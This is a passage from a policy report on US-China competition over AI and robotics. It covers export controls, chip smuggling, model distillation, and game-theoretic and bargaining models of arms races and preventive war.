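In robotics, the United States is restricting imports and China is about to restrict exports. On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred imports of new models of foreign-made mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged machines, by adding them to its Covered List. It did the same for foreign-made power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. The FCC said the devices could make supply chains vulnerable and expose critical infrastructure to cyberattack, according to *China vows to protect firms after US robot, inverter import bans* (Tao, Chi and Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. The notice does not mention China, but the article cites a Reuters report that the FCC would probably exempt many suppliers outside China.

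China's foreign ministry replied that Washington was stretching the idea of national security too far, and that protectionism would hurt American companies and consumers. Su, the Omdia analyst, expected little overall effect on Chinese manufacturers. More than 80 per cent of the roughly 16,000 humanoid robots installed worldwide in 2025 were in China, so most of the market is at home.

An American bar on importing Chinese robots still lets China make, use and improve them, so it isn't access denial as this report uses the term. Chinese firms lose American sales and the chance to learn from American customers, while American firms lose the chance to use and study Chinese robots. But the bar protects American manufacturers from Chinese competition, and a country that no longer relies on its rival's robots has less to fear if the rival later withholds them.

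China took a step towards withholding robots on 30 November 2026. Its commerce ministry and customs administration published Announcement No. 63, which from 29 December requires an export licence for some legged robots, their joints, and related software and know-how. A robot needs a licence if it meets any one of the thresholds listed in *China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December* (Stan, 2026).

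| Feature | Threshold for a legged robot |
|---|---|
| Weight | At least 80 kg with its battery, or 65 kg without |
| Temperature | Works stably at 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below |
| Communications | Radio or satellite links |
| Top speed | 20 km/h |
| Range | 15 km |
| Obstacles | Jumps 60 cm or climbs 30 cm |

The thresholds for speed, range, jumping and climbing are higher for robots with wheels on their legs. The announcement also covers joints made for the controlled robots if their torque exceeds both 200 newton-metres (about the turning force of a 20 kg weight at the end of a one-metre bar) and 100 newton-metres per kilogram of the joint's own weight. Exporters must declare the specifications of robots that fall just short of a threshold, and customs officers can hold a shipment if they doubt the declaration.

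These limits describe something like a heavy robot dog that can cross rough ground in bad weather. The hardware rule leaves out robots with one or two legs, unless they can join together into a controlled robot, so it doesn't cover most humanoids. The rules on software and know-how, however, apply to every kind of legged robot, and cover operating systems, simulators, and the systems that collect data and train a robot's AI. TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) also lists dexterous hands, perception, navigation and the coordination of several robots. China is therefore restricting the knowledge of how to make humanoids more than the finished product. A foreign warehouse could still buy a Chinese humanoid without a licence for the machine itself, but a foreign manufacturer would need a licence to get Chinese tools and methods for building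 its own.

According to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that the items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, that the controls follow common international practice, and that China will approve applications that meet the requirements. The rules are not yet in force, so nobody can know how strict the licensing will be. Investors expected some harm to Chinese firms, and shares in the robot maker Unitree fell by as much as 9.2 per cent.

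### Materials and know-how

China's strongest means of denial is further up the supply chain, in rare earths. These metals go into the magnets that make electric motors small and powerful, including the motors in robot joints. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven of them and the magnets that contain them. In October it announced controls on five more, and on some goods that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths. It suspended the October controls for a year after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce, but kept the April ones.

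In return, the United States suspended a September 2025 rule that had extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, and so covered many more Chinese firms. The suspension runs until 9 November 2026 unless the bureau responsible extends it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). US officials complained that deliveries of rare earths were falling short. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, and China's October 2025 controls should stay suspended until then if the extension covers every part of the deal. China had also suspended a separate ban on selling the United States antimony and two materials that chipmakers use, gallium and germanium. On 20 November China Money Network's *Xi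 Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reported that this suspension was due to end later that month. The leaders had just met in Shenzhen without reaching a new agreement on rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

A licence system lets a government apply pressure without announcing a ban. Officials can approve applications slowly, or approve less than the buyer asked for, and deny that they are refusing anyone. An American magnet buyer whose order is late may not know whether China is delaying it to apply pressure or has a backlog of paperwork. If the US government assumes the delay is deliberate, it may retaliate for something China did not intend.

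Both countries also restrict technical knowledge, as well as products. China's draft list from October 2026 includes methods for designing some AI and memory chips, twelve solar technologies and five in biomedicine. In July the US Defense Department updated a list it uses to counter unauthorised technology transfers, which now names 130 universities and research institutes in China, Russia and Iran. Tao and colleagues report that China's commerce ministry accused the department of turning research cooperation into a weapon. Such measures are hard to enforce fully because researchers can learn from published papers or by changing jobs.

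### What companies withhold

AI companies deny access for their own reasons, even when no government asks them to. The simplest way is to keep a model internal. A developer can use its strongest model to write code and run experiments for months before releasing it to customers. If AI speeds up AI research, those months could widen the company's lead. Outsiders, including foreign intelligence agencies, may then underestimate that lead.

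Companies also choose their customers. Mythos is available only to selected customers, a restriction its developer can defend on safety grounds because a model that finds flaws in every major operating system would help criminals as well as defenders. Other restrictions are based on nationality. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate.

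A third way is through the terms of service. In a November 2026 article, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. The restriction is aimed at *distillation*, the training of one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. It applies to American start-ups as much as to Chinese laboratories, so it protects the companies' business whether or not it helps preserve the national lead. But it does little to stop a foreign developer that a US court cannot easily reach.

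Chinese companies have so far been more willing to share. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, it also released a technical report and important parts of the software it had used for training. Sharing could be good business for a company that is behind, since free models attract users and developers who might otherwise pay an American firm. If a Chinese company took the lead, it would gain less from sharing, and Beijing would have more reason to forbid it.

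### Why a company's lead can look like its country's

A company's commercial decision can alarm a foreign government that sees the company as part of the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, gives several reasons why a rival might see AI companies this way. The US government can buy a company's most powerful systems even if the company stays independent, and the Pentagon has already made awards worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Governments and AI companies may also grow closer, and a rival may believe they are close even when they are not.

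Their example of the last point is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed the best human players at the board game Go. Quoting a 2025 study by Xiao, they report that Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections" between DeepMind's abilities and American state power. The researchers treated a private firm's abilities as an extension of those of the United States, even though AlphaGo had no military purpose and DeepMind, while owned by Google, was based in London.

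This evidence concerns military researchers, who have a professional interest in foreign threats, and does not show that China's leaders shared their view. Recent events could support either reading. Nvidia lobbied for months against its own government's chip controls, and the Commerce Department had to order Anthropic to withdraw its models, so the companies and the state want different things. But the order also showed that the government could take charge of a private company's best models within days. A Chinese planner who has to prepare for the worst would care more about this power than about whether Anthropic agreed.

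American rules make much the same assumption about Chinese companies. The remote-access rule applies to firms whose headquarters or parent company is in China, even without evidence that they work for the Chinese military. The reasoning is that Beijing could demand their help at any time. By the same logic, a Chinese official has little reason to distinguish a model that Anthropic reserves for approved American institutions from one that belongs to the US government.

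## How denial slows a rival and spurs it to build its own

A state that can no longer buy chips from its rival loses computing power at once. But its own chipmakers gain the customers who used to buy abroad, and may eventually make up the loss. The effect of denial depends on how quickly the state can build its own supply and how much it can smuggle, rent or copy in the meantime.

### What controls would do to China's computing power

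Rhodium Group compared two policies Washington could adopt. Under a "transactional" policy, Chinese companies could still rent American AI chips remotely, but through large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, Washington would crack down on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. For each policy, it estimated how many times as much compute the United States would have as all Chinese firms combined, counting what those firms rent abroad.

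Strict enforcement raises the American lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. Under the transactional policy, the lead peaks at 7 times that year and then shrinks. The result in 2030 depends heavily on how many AI chips China can make.

| US compute in 2030 as a multiple of China's | If China's chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

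These estimates allow a rough test of the argument that strict controls backfire by making China self-sufficient. In the case least favourable to controls, strict enforcement guarantees that China's chip industry succeeds, and a transactional policy guarantees that it fails. Even then, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement still produces the larger lead in 2027. On Rhodium Group's figures, a backlash could therefore cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030 but not reverse it. The years after 2030 might look worse for Washington, because China could keep expanding its large chip industry and would no longer fear being cut off.

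A lead in compute also produces a smaller lead in how fast software improves. With the illustrative λ of one half from the equation for software progress, twelve times the compute would let American developers improve equally good software about 3.5 times as fast as Chinese developers, and six times the compute about 2.4 times as fast. Doubling the lead in compute would therefore increase the lead in speed by around 40 per cent.

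Rhodium Group doubts that Washington will fully adopt either policy. Fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House make a muddled middle course more likely. Beijing would keep building its own industry in the meantime.

Chinese chips are also individually weaker. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main AI chip designer. He thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027 and attributes much of it to American and allied controls. Three months after its release, Huawei's newest chip still lagged behind one that Nvidia brought out in 2022. A Chinese company can partly make up for weak chips by linking more of them together, but this uses more electricity and requires Chinese factories to produce more chips.

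### Smuggled and rented chips

The simplest way round a ban is diversion, in which a company in Malaysia, say, orders servers for its own data centre and then sends them on to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. A typical nuclear reactor generates about one gigawatt.

Part of their evidence comes from public trade statistics. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country that made it. If a Taiwanese server travels to China through Malaysia, Taiwan lists an export to Malaysia and China lists an import from Taiwan. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Many of these imports could be ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers that pass through Malaysia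 and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues say only AI servers cost that much. They estimate the suspect trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

The price is stronger evidence than the mismatch in the records, which would appear even if every server were legal. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which published the estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, sells data on the chip industry and relied partly on private sources. Prosecutors under the Trump administration have also charged seventeen people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026).

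The two departments issued that statement to explain what they had done about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and a partner of Nvidia. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible diversion. In June 2025 American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

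The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026. They now need a licence for any American goods, and officials will normally refuse it. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had occurred. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Singapore's police had found no offence by mid-November but were still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

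The case is better evidence of slow enforcement than of smuggling. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted its export-control bureau, and that it delayed the blacklisting for months while the treasury secretary pressed for it. Diplomacy also delays enforcement. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), says the department had blacklisted nobody since October 2025. It had held back from listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

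The remote-access rule of November 2026, which restricts renting chips in foreign data centres, has already had an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans.

For Washington, the advantage of renting over smuggling is that the chips' owner can cut off the customer. This is part of the case for the transactional policy. But the customer keeps any model it has already trained, so the threat of a cutoff applies only to future work.

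### Copying models through distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from an American model without obtaining the chips that trained it. The developer sends the model many questions and records its answers, along with its reasoning where available. It then trains its own model to produce similar text. The new model gains some of the American model's ability, and its developer avoids much of the trial and error that went into the original.

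In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies called the extraction the core of the firms' development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. The firms allegedly hid behind proxy services, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked them.

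Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when the two governments discussed it in July. The American agencies themselves call it legitimate and useful in research, but they object to the scale, the evasion of blocks on Chinese users and the breach of the companies' terms. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

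Copying would help explain how Chinese models can be only a few months behind when American developers have several times the compute. But a developer can distil only a model it can query. If American companies kept their best systems for internal use, Chinese firms would have to steal them or do the research themselves. Distillation is also better for following a leader than for overtaking one, since the best model's answers contain little about how to build a better one.

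### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

If a Chinese company can choose between an Nvidia chip and a weaker Huawei chip at the same price, it buys Nvidia's, and Huawei earns less money for research and learns less from customers. If Washington bans the Nvidia chip, the company has to buy from Huawei, even if it dislikes the product. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* says this kind of steady demand lets manufacturers cut costs, pay for research and justify larger factories. China combines a protected home market with huge production capacity, and Rhodium Group thinks only a coalition of Western countries could match China's scale.

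Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, adds that tighter controls would waste a chance to keep China dependent on American compute. The Cipher Brief, a security publication, argues that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to make better use of what they had. Its example is DeepSeek, whose R1 model came close to an OpenAI reasoning model without the most advanced American chips. The example is weaker now, because the September advisory alleges that DeepSeek trained R1 using distillation, a way of copying another model's abilities. DeepSeek's engineers may still have been inventive as well.

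The main reply is that China had already decided to replace American chips. In *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies dates the policy to 2014, when Beijing announced more than $100 billion in subsidies for its chip industry. In 2015, its Made in China 2025 plan set the goal of basically replacing imported chips in key industries. The main American controls on AI chips came in 2022. Allen concludes that there was no realistic chance of talking China out of its policy.

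But the same article cites evidence that the Chinese military was still choosing American AI chips five years after the plan. Researchers at Georgetown University reviewed 21,088 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020, and every AI chip purchase among them specified an American product. Allen also acknowledges that China redoubled its efforts after the first Trump administration imposed sanctions on the technology companies ZTE and Huawei. American pressure probably made the existing policy more urgent and gave Chinese buyers a reason to follow it.

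The controls affect the supply of Chinese chips as well as demand for them. A Chinese chipmaker with guaranteed customers still needs machines to make its chips. When Allen wrote, in the first year or so after the October 2022 controls, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands accounted for nearly 90 per cent of worldwide sales of such machines. He judged Chinese equipment makers to be more than fifteen years behind, a figure that may now be out of date, and wrote that China might spend a trillion dollars and still fail. A ban on finished chips helps Chinese chipmakers sell their own, so a government that wanted to avoid this could sell China chips and withhold the machines to make production harder.

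Chip sales now seem unlikely to slow China's chip industry, because Beijing is already protecting it by restricting imports of Nvidia's H200. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests two possible motives for such restrictions in its discussion of the B30A, a more powerful Nvidia chip. If Beijing wants to protect companies such as Huawei, limited American sales might in theory take some of their market. If it is only bargaining for better chips, the sales would give it what it wants and reduce America's advantage in compute.

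Nobody can observe how China would have acted without the controls, so the dispute will not be settled soon. The evidence suggests that China would have tried to make its own AI chips anyway, that denial forced its companies to buy them sooner, and that the controls on chipmaking machines have so far kept those chips inferior. Offering to sell again would not restore the old dependence, because Chinese planners now know how quickly Washington can withdraw the offer.

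### Third countries that fear being cut off

Other governments, including allies Washington had no wish to weaken, learned the same lesson from the temporary loss of Anthropic's best models in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country that relies on foreign AI to defend its power grid or hospitals against hackers could lose that defence within days. The obvious response is "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself, but they think this is only partly feasible. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for the most advanced models, and the cost of building such models multiplies by two to three and a half every year.

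Running a model is much cheaper than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise smaller countries to run models on their own computers, pool resources with neighbours and negotiate guarantees of access. They also suggest keeping open-weight models as a reserve. British and American government testers found in July that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed an average of about 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. So a country that lost access to American AI would still have a usable, though weaker, substitute.

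But it would be relying on China. Beijing's draft export list could cover later models of Kimi K3's size, in which case other countries would have no assured supply of the best models from either power. Few of them can train their own, but many can buy chips and build data centres. If they did, computing power would be spread more widely and smuggling would be harder to detect.

### Richardson's model of an arms race

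So far the argument has been about one side's response. In an arms race each side also responds to the other's response. The British mathematician and physicist Lewis Fry Richardson described this process with two equations in the first half of the twentieth century:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the armaments of two states, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast they change. The terms ky and lx represent fear, which makes each state arm faster when the other has more weapons. The terms ax and by represent the cost of maintaining an arsenal, which slows further growth as the arsenal gets larger. The constants g and h represent standing grievances or ambitions, which would make a state arm even if its rival had no weapons. In this report, x and y can stand for chips and factories as well as weapons.

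The build-up stops when both rates of change are zero. Solving the equations for that point gives:

x = (kh + bg) / (ab − kl)

y = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

The balance is stable if ab is larger than kl, meaning the restraining effect of cost outweighs the effect of fear. If a and b are 1, k and l are 0.5, and g and h are 1, both states settle at 2. If the second state's grievance, h, then doubles, that state settles at about 3.33. The first state also rises, to about 2.67, because it reacts to its rival even though its own grievance has not changed.

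If k and l rise to 1.1, no balance is possible. With both sides at 2, fear adds 2.2 to each side's rate of growth and grievance adds 1, while cost takes away only 2. Each side's growth frightens the other into growing faster. After ten units of time both would have reached about 23, and they would keep growing without limit.

Denial could plausibly raise three of these numbers for the shut-out state. It could raise h by creating a new grievance. It could raise l, since a state that cannot buy its rival's technology has more to fear from each advance. It should also raise b, because making chips at home is more expensive than importing them. The first two changes push the state to build more, and the third pushes it to build less. If h doubles to 2 but b rises from 1 to 1.5, both sides settle at 2 again.

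That result may not last. Once the shut-out state learns to make its own chips cheaply, b falls back to 1, but the grievance may remain. If it does, the two sides move towards 2.67 and 3.33. In this example, denial seems harmless while it works, and the extra arms build-up comes after the rival has caught up.

The numbers are invented, and k and l would be hard to measure for AI. The model also assumes that states only react to each other's arsenals, without planning ahead, bargaining or lying. It leaves out technological leads that make old equipment worthless, and software whose strength a rival cannot see. It also does not predict war, since two states might fight while their arsenals were stable, or keep building for decades without fighting.

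### Races in which states choose

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses game theory to model two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each chooses either a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety, without knowing what the other will choose. In the model, one of them is certain to build AGI first.

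The winner receives a benefit A. The loser receives a smaller benefit B from adopting the technology later. If either country speeds up, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as loss of control or war. Two countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of winning. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to some number w below one half. Speeding up against a cautious rival is then worthwhile if:

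(0.5 − w) × (A − B) > c

The left side is the improvement in a country's chance of winning, multiplied by what winning is worth. When it exceeds c, the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by speeding up, regardless of what the other does, but both would be better off if neither sped up. When c is larger, mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by breaking it alone. Mutual racing is also stable, so each country needs to be confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself.

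Access denial lowers B, because coming second is worth less if the winner means to keep its technology to itself. The table shows an illustrative case in which A is 10, c is 2 and w is one quarter. In the middle column the winner shares enough for B to be 4, and in the last column it withholds so much that B is only 1.

| Choices | Winner shares (B = 4) | Winner withholds (B = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 7 each | 5.5 each |
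| One speeds up | 6.5 for that country, 3.5 for the other | 5.75 for that country, 1.25 for the other |
| Both speed up | 5 each | 3.5 each |

When the winner shares, a country that breaks the mutual restraint lowers its own payoff from 7 to 6.5, so neither has a reason to do it. When the winner withholds, speeding up alone raises a country's payoff from 5.5 to 5.75. Both countries therefore speed up, and each ends with 3.5. The dangers of racing are the same in both cases, so the expectation of being shut out is enough to start the race.

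Withholding chips could have the opposite effect. A country with too little compute may barely improve its chances by hurrying, so it has less reason to accept the risk. Abraham and colleagues assume two equal countries and list unequal ones as a possible extension, so their results don't show which effect is larger for the United States and China. The formula suggests that it would be safer to deny a rival the means of getting AGI first while promising it a share of the benefits, but the rival might not believe the promise.

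Abraham and colleagues also study a contest with many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody reaches AGI, and the countries collect smaller returns from ordinary progress. Let C be a country's return when both hold back, and F its return when it alone speeds up. If each country keeps to one pace until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when:

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − w)(A − B) − c) < C − F

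In the withholding case above, the second bracket equals 0.25. If p is 0.9, so that AGI is probably some way off, the left side is about 0.03, and holding back needs to have only a slightly higher payoff than speeding up before AGI arrives. If p is 0.5, its payoff has to be 0.25 higher. Agreement therefore becomes harder as AGI approaches. It may already be hard, because companies that release better models sooner usually attract more customers. If speeding up has the higher payoff even before AGI arrives, C − F is negative and the condition cannot hold while the prisoner's dilemma lasts.

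Countries could also agree to hold back until one of them cheats, and then to race permanently. That can work if AGI is distant and countries are better off if they all hold back than if they all race. But each must be able to find out what the others are doing, which is difficult when much of the work is software running in closed data centres.

A second RAND author, Root (2026), is less hopeful about long contests. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the one-round game both choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated rounds, powerful new weapons and the possibility of preemptive attack, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse, whereas in the earlier study repetition sometimes makes restraint possible. The disagreement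 shows how much such results depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses.

In both studies, the dangers of AGI could make cooperation rational. In Root's last version, dangers such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology accumulate for everyone, which may give the players reason to cooperate against proliferation. In the other study, cooperation becomes stable when both countries judge c to be large enough. In either model, a government that regards AGI as a prize with few risks will race, and its rival will then do best to race too.

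### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

All these models assume that both sides want to win. China clearly wants to be a leading AI power. Its 2017 national strategy, quoted in the CSIS article, called AI "a new focus of international competition". But a country can want strong AI industries and armed forces without trying to be first to build a machine that far surpasses people.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that Beijing is racing to acquire AGI. The most explicit official call for a race that they cite came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. In 2024 it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues note that technology companies do much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat, and compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated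 foreign dangers. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about using AI throughout its economy than about building the most advanced models.

China left hundreds of thousands of H200 chips in Hong Kong for the sake of its own chipmakers. A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two, and thought the winner would dominate the world, would presumably want every powerful chip it could get. China's choice is therefore fairly strong evidence against an all-out race, although Beijing may have been holding out for better chips, and some Chinese companies were renting or smuggling them anyway.

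Other evidence is less reassuring. If the American agencies are right about distillation, Chinese developers are working hard to stay close to the leaders and would be well placed to race later. Rendall and colleagues' argument also rested partly on the absence of the strict technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and Washington's remote-access rule and China's planned limits on exporting AI have weakened it. A secret programme might also leave few public traces.

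On balance, China appears to be competing for AI leadership and for independence from American suppliers, but not yet putting everything into building superintelligence. That could change if its leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead and would share none of the benefits. Strict controls might persuade them of this more than talk of a race would, because the controls would show that Washington was willing to give up billions of dollars in sales to stay ahead.

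## When a state that is falling behind would attack

A state that expects to fall further behind has a motive to fight while it still can. The leading state has a motive to prevent this, because it will be in a stronger position later if it avoids war now. It could offer the weaker state chips, money or territory to stay at peace. To explain a preventive war, one therefore has to explain why such an offer would fail.

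### Why costly wars are a puzzle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states that have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split or fight for the whole sum. Each has an even chance of winning, and a war costs each of them $20, or $40 in total. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better under any split that gives each of them more than $30.

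The same holds when one side is stronger. Suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and let cA and cB be each side's losses from fighting, as shares of the prize. Both states prefer peace to war if a peaceful split gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. If A becomes stronger, this range moves in its favour but does not disappear. The weaker state has to accept a smaller share, but still does better than it would by fighting.

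The argument assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide whatever is in dispute. Fearon thinks they usually can divide it, since governments can offer money or trade one issue for another. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Access to AI is also easy to divide. A government can vary how many chips it lets rivals buy, how fast they are and who may use them, as the United States already does with the H200.

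Fearon finds two convincing explanations of why leaders who weigh the costs might still fight. One is that each side knows things the other does not and has reasons to hide them. If both are certain of winning the $100, fighting seems worth $80 to each, and no split can give both that much. In 1904 Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they would not have believed a boast about its army, and explaining its war plan would have ruined the plan. AI could make this problem worse, because a state that demonstrates a secret way into its rival's networks also shows the rival what to repair.

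The other explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides know exactly how strong they are and will be.

### A worked example

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes two states that share a continuing stream of benefits. Either can fight at any time to lock in its expected share. To avoid war, a state that is weak now but rising must offer the other state at least as much as that state could get by fighting. The rising state can promise to keep providing benefits after it becomes strong, but no court or police force will enforce the promise.

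Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year, and each state values next year's benefits at nine-tenths of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9). Holding the whole prize forever is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Each side loses 2 by fighting, and the winner keeps the whole prize forever. The follower has a 0.5 chance of winning today, so fighting is worth (0.5 × 10) − 2 = 3 to it.

If it stays at peace, the most it can receive this year is the whole prize, 1. Assume that from next year the leader drives the hardest bargain it can and gives the follower only what it could get by fighting then. If the follower's chance of winning has dropped to 0.35 by that time, peace is worth at most:

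1 + 0.9 × (3.5 − 2) = 2.35

The follower attacks because 2.35 is less than 3, even though the leader would gladly have given up the whole prize for a year to avoid the war.

If the follower's chance falls only to 0.45, peace is worth up to 3.25 and a bargain exists, though the follower will insist on at least three-quarters of this year's prize. If its chance falls below about 0.42, no bargain exists. The last row of the table shows that the speed of the fall matters as well as its size.

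| Follower's chance of winning, now 0.5 | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.45 next year | 3 | 3.25 | Bargain possible |
| Falls to 0.35 next year | 3 | 2.35 | War |
| Falls to 0.425 next year and 0.35 the year after | 3 | 3.025 | Bargain possible |

If the same decline takes two years, the leader can avoid war, but only by giving the follower 97.5 per cent of the prize in the first year and 90 per cent in the second.

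The assumption of a hard bargain makes a great difference. Powell asks instead how much the leader could credibly give. After the fall to 0.35, the leader could get (0.65 × 10) − 2 = 4.5 by fighting. It would never settle for less, but it could leave the follower the other 5.5. Peace would then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.95, and the follower would attack only if its chance of winning were about to fall to roughly 2 per cent. Powell's condition for war is:

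δM1(t + 1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

B is the value of the whole prize, δ is the discount factor, and M1 and M2 are what the leader and the follower could secure by fighting at a given time. The left side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. In the example, the left side is 1.05 and the right side is 4, so the states can avoid war if the follower expects generous treatment once it is weak.

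### When war costs more than the prize

If a war costs more than 5, a follower with an even chance of winning does better to surrender the whole prize than to fight. At a cost of 6, for example, fighting is worth −1 and surrendering is worth 0. A war between nuclear powers could easily cost that much.

But being dominated may be worse than having nothing. The leader might replace the follower's government or take away its independence. Count this as a loss of 1 a year, or 10 in total, whether it results from defeat in war or from a peaceful decline. Suppose also that the leader is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so that the follower's chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to zero next year. At a cost of 6, the follower compares:

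Fighting now: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −10) − 6 = −6

Staying at peace: 1 + (0.9 × −10) = −8

Fighting would be terrible for the follower, but less terrible than not fighting. It would attack as long as its losses from war were below 8, even though it would never have fought such a war over the prize alone. A leader that only wanted to get rich could prevent the attack by convincing the follower that it would leave the follower's government in place.

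### Other bargains that are hard to keep

Some concessions leave a state with less bargaining power afterwards. Powell's examples are two pieces of militarily valuable territory, Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the Six Day War of 1967. Powell cites later work by Fearon which found that such concessions need not lead to war if each one shifts the balance only slightly, because the two sides can keep adjusting the terms. War becomes a risk when the next concession would shift the balance sharply, as when an army gains a mountain pass. By this logic, a follower could sell minerals to the leader in small lots for many years, but might fight before agreeing to close its only advanced chip factory.

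A large advantage in striking first can also make a bargain impossible. If the side that attacks first has a 75 per cent chance of winning Fearon's $100, attacking is worth $55 to each side after the cost of fighting, and no split can give both that much. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power, since a state that waits gives its rival the advantage. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often large enough to cause a war by itself. He considers fear of decline more important, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

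Powell adds that a long arms race can cost more than a war. In the worked example, suppose power is not shifting and each state keeps half the prize, worth 5 over time. If each must spend more than 0.2 a year on arms to deter the other, each gets less from peace than the 3 it could expect from fighting. Both would be better off disarming, but each would have to trust the other not to rearm.

### Hidden build-ups and mistaken wars

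*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's own decision to invest in its armed forces. Many other models of preventive war treat these shifts as something that simply happens, like faster economic growth. In its model, peace prevails if a rival can see the investment perfectly, because the rival's threat to attack persuades the state not to invest. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to complete it in secret. Its rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is investing.

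Debs and Monteiro have applied this argument to the Iraq War. The United States invaded in 2003 to end Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but US inspectors later found no active ones.

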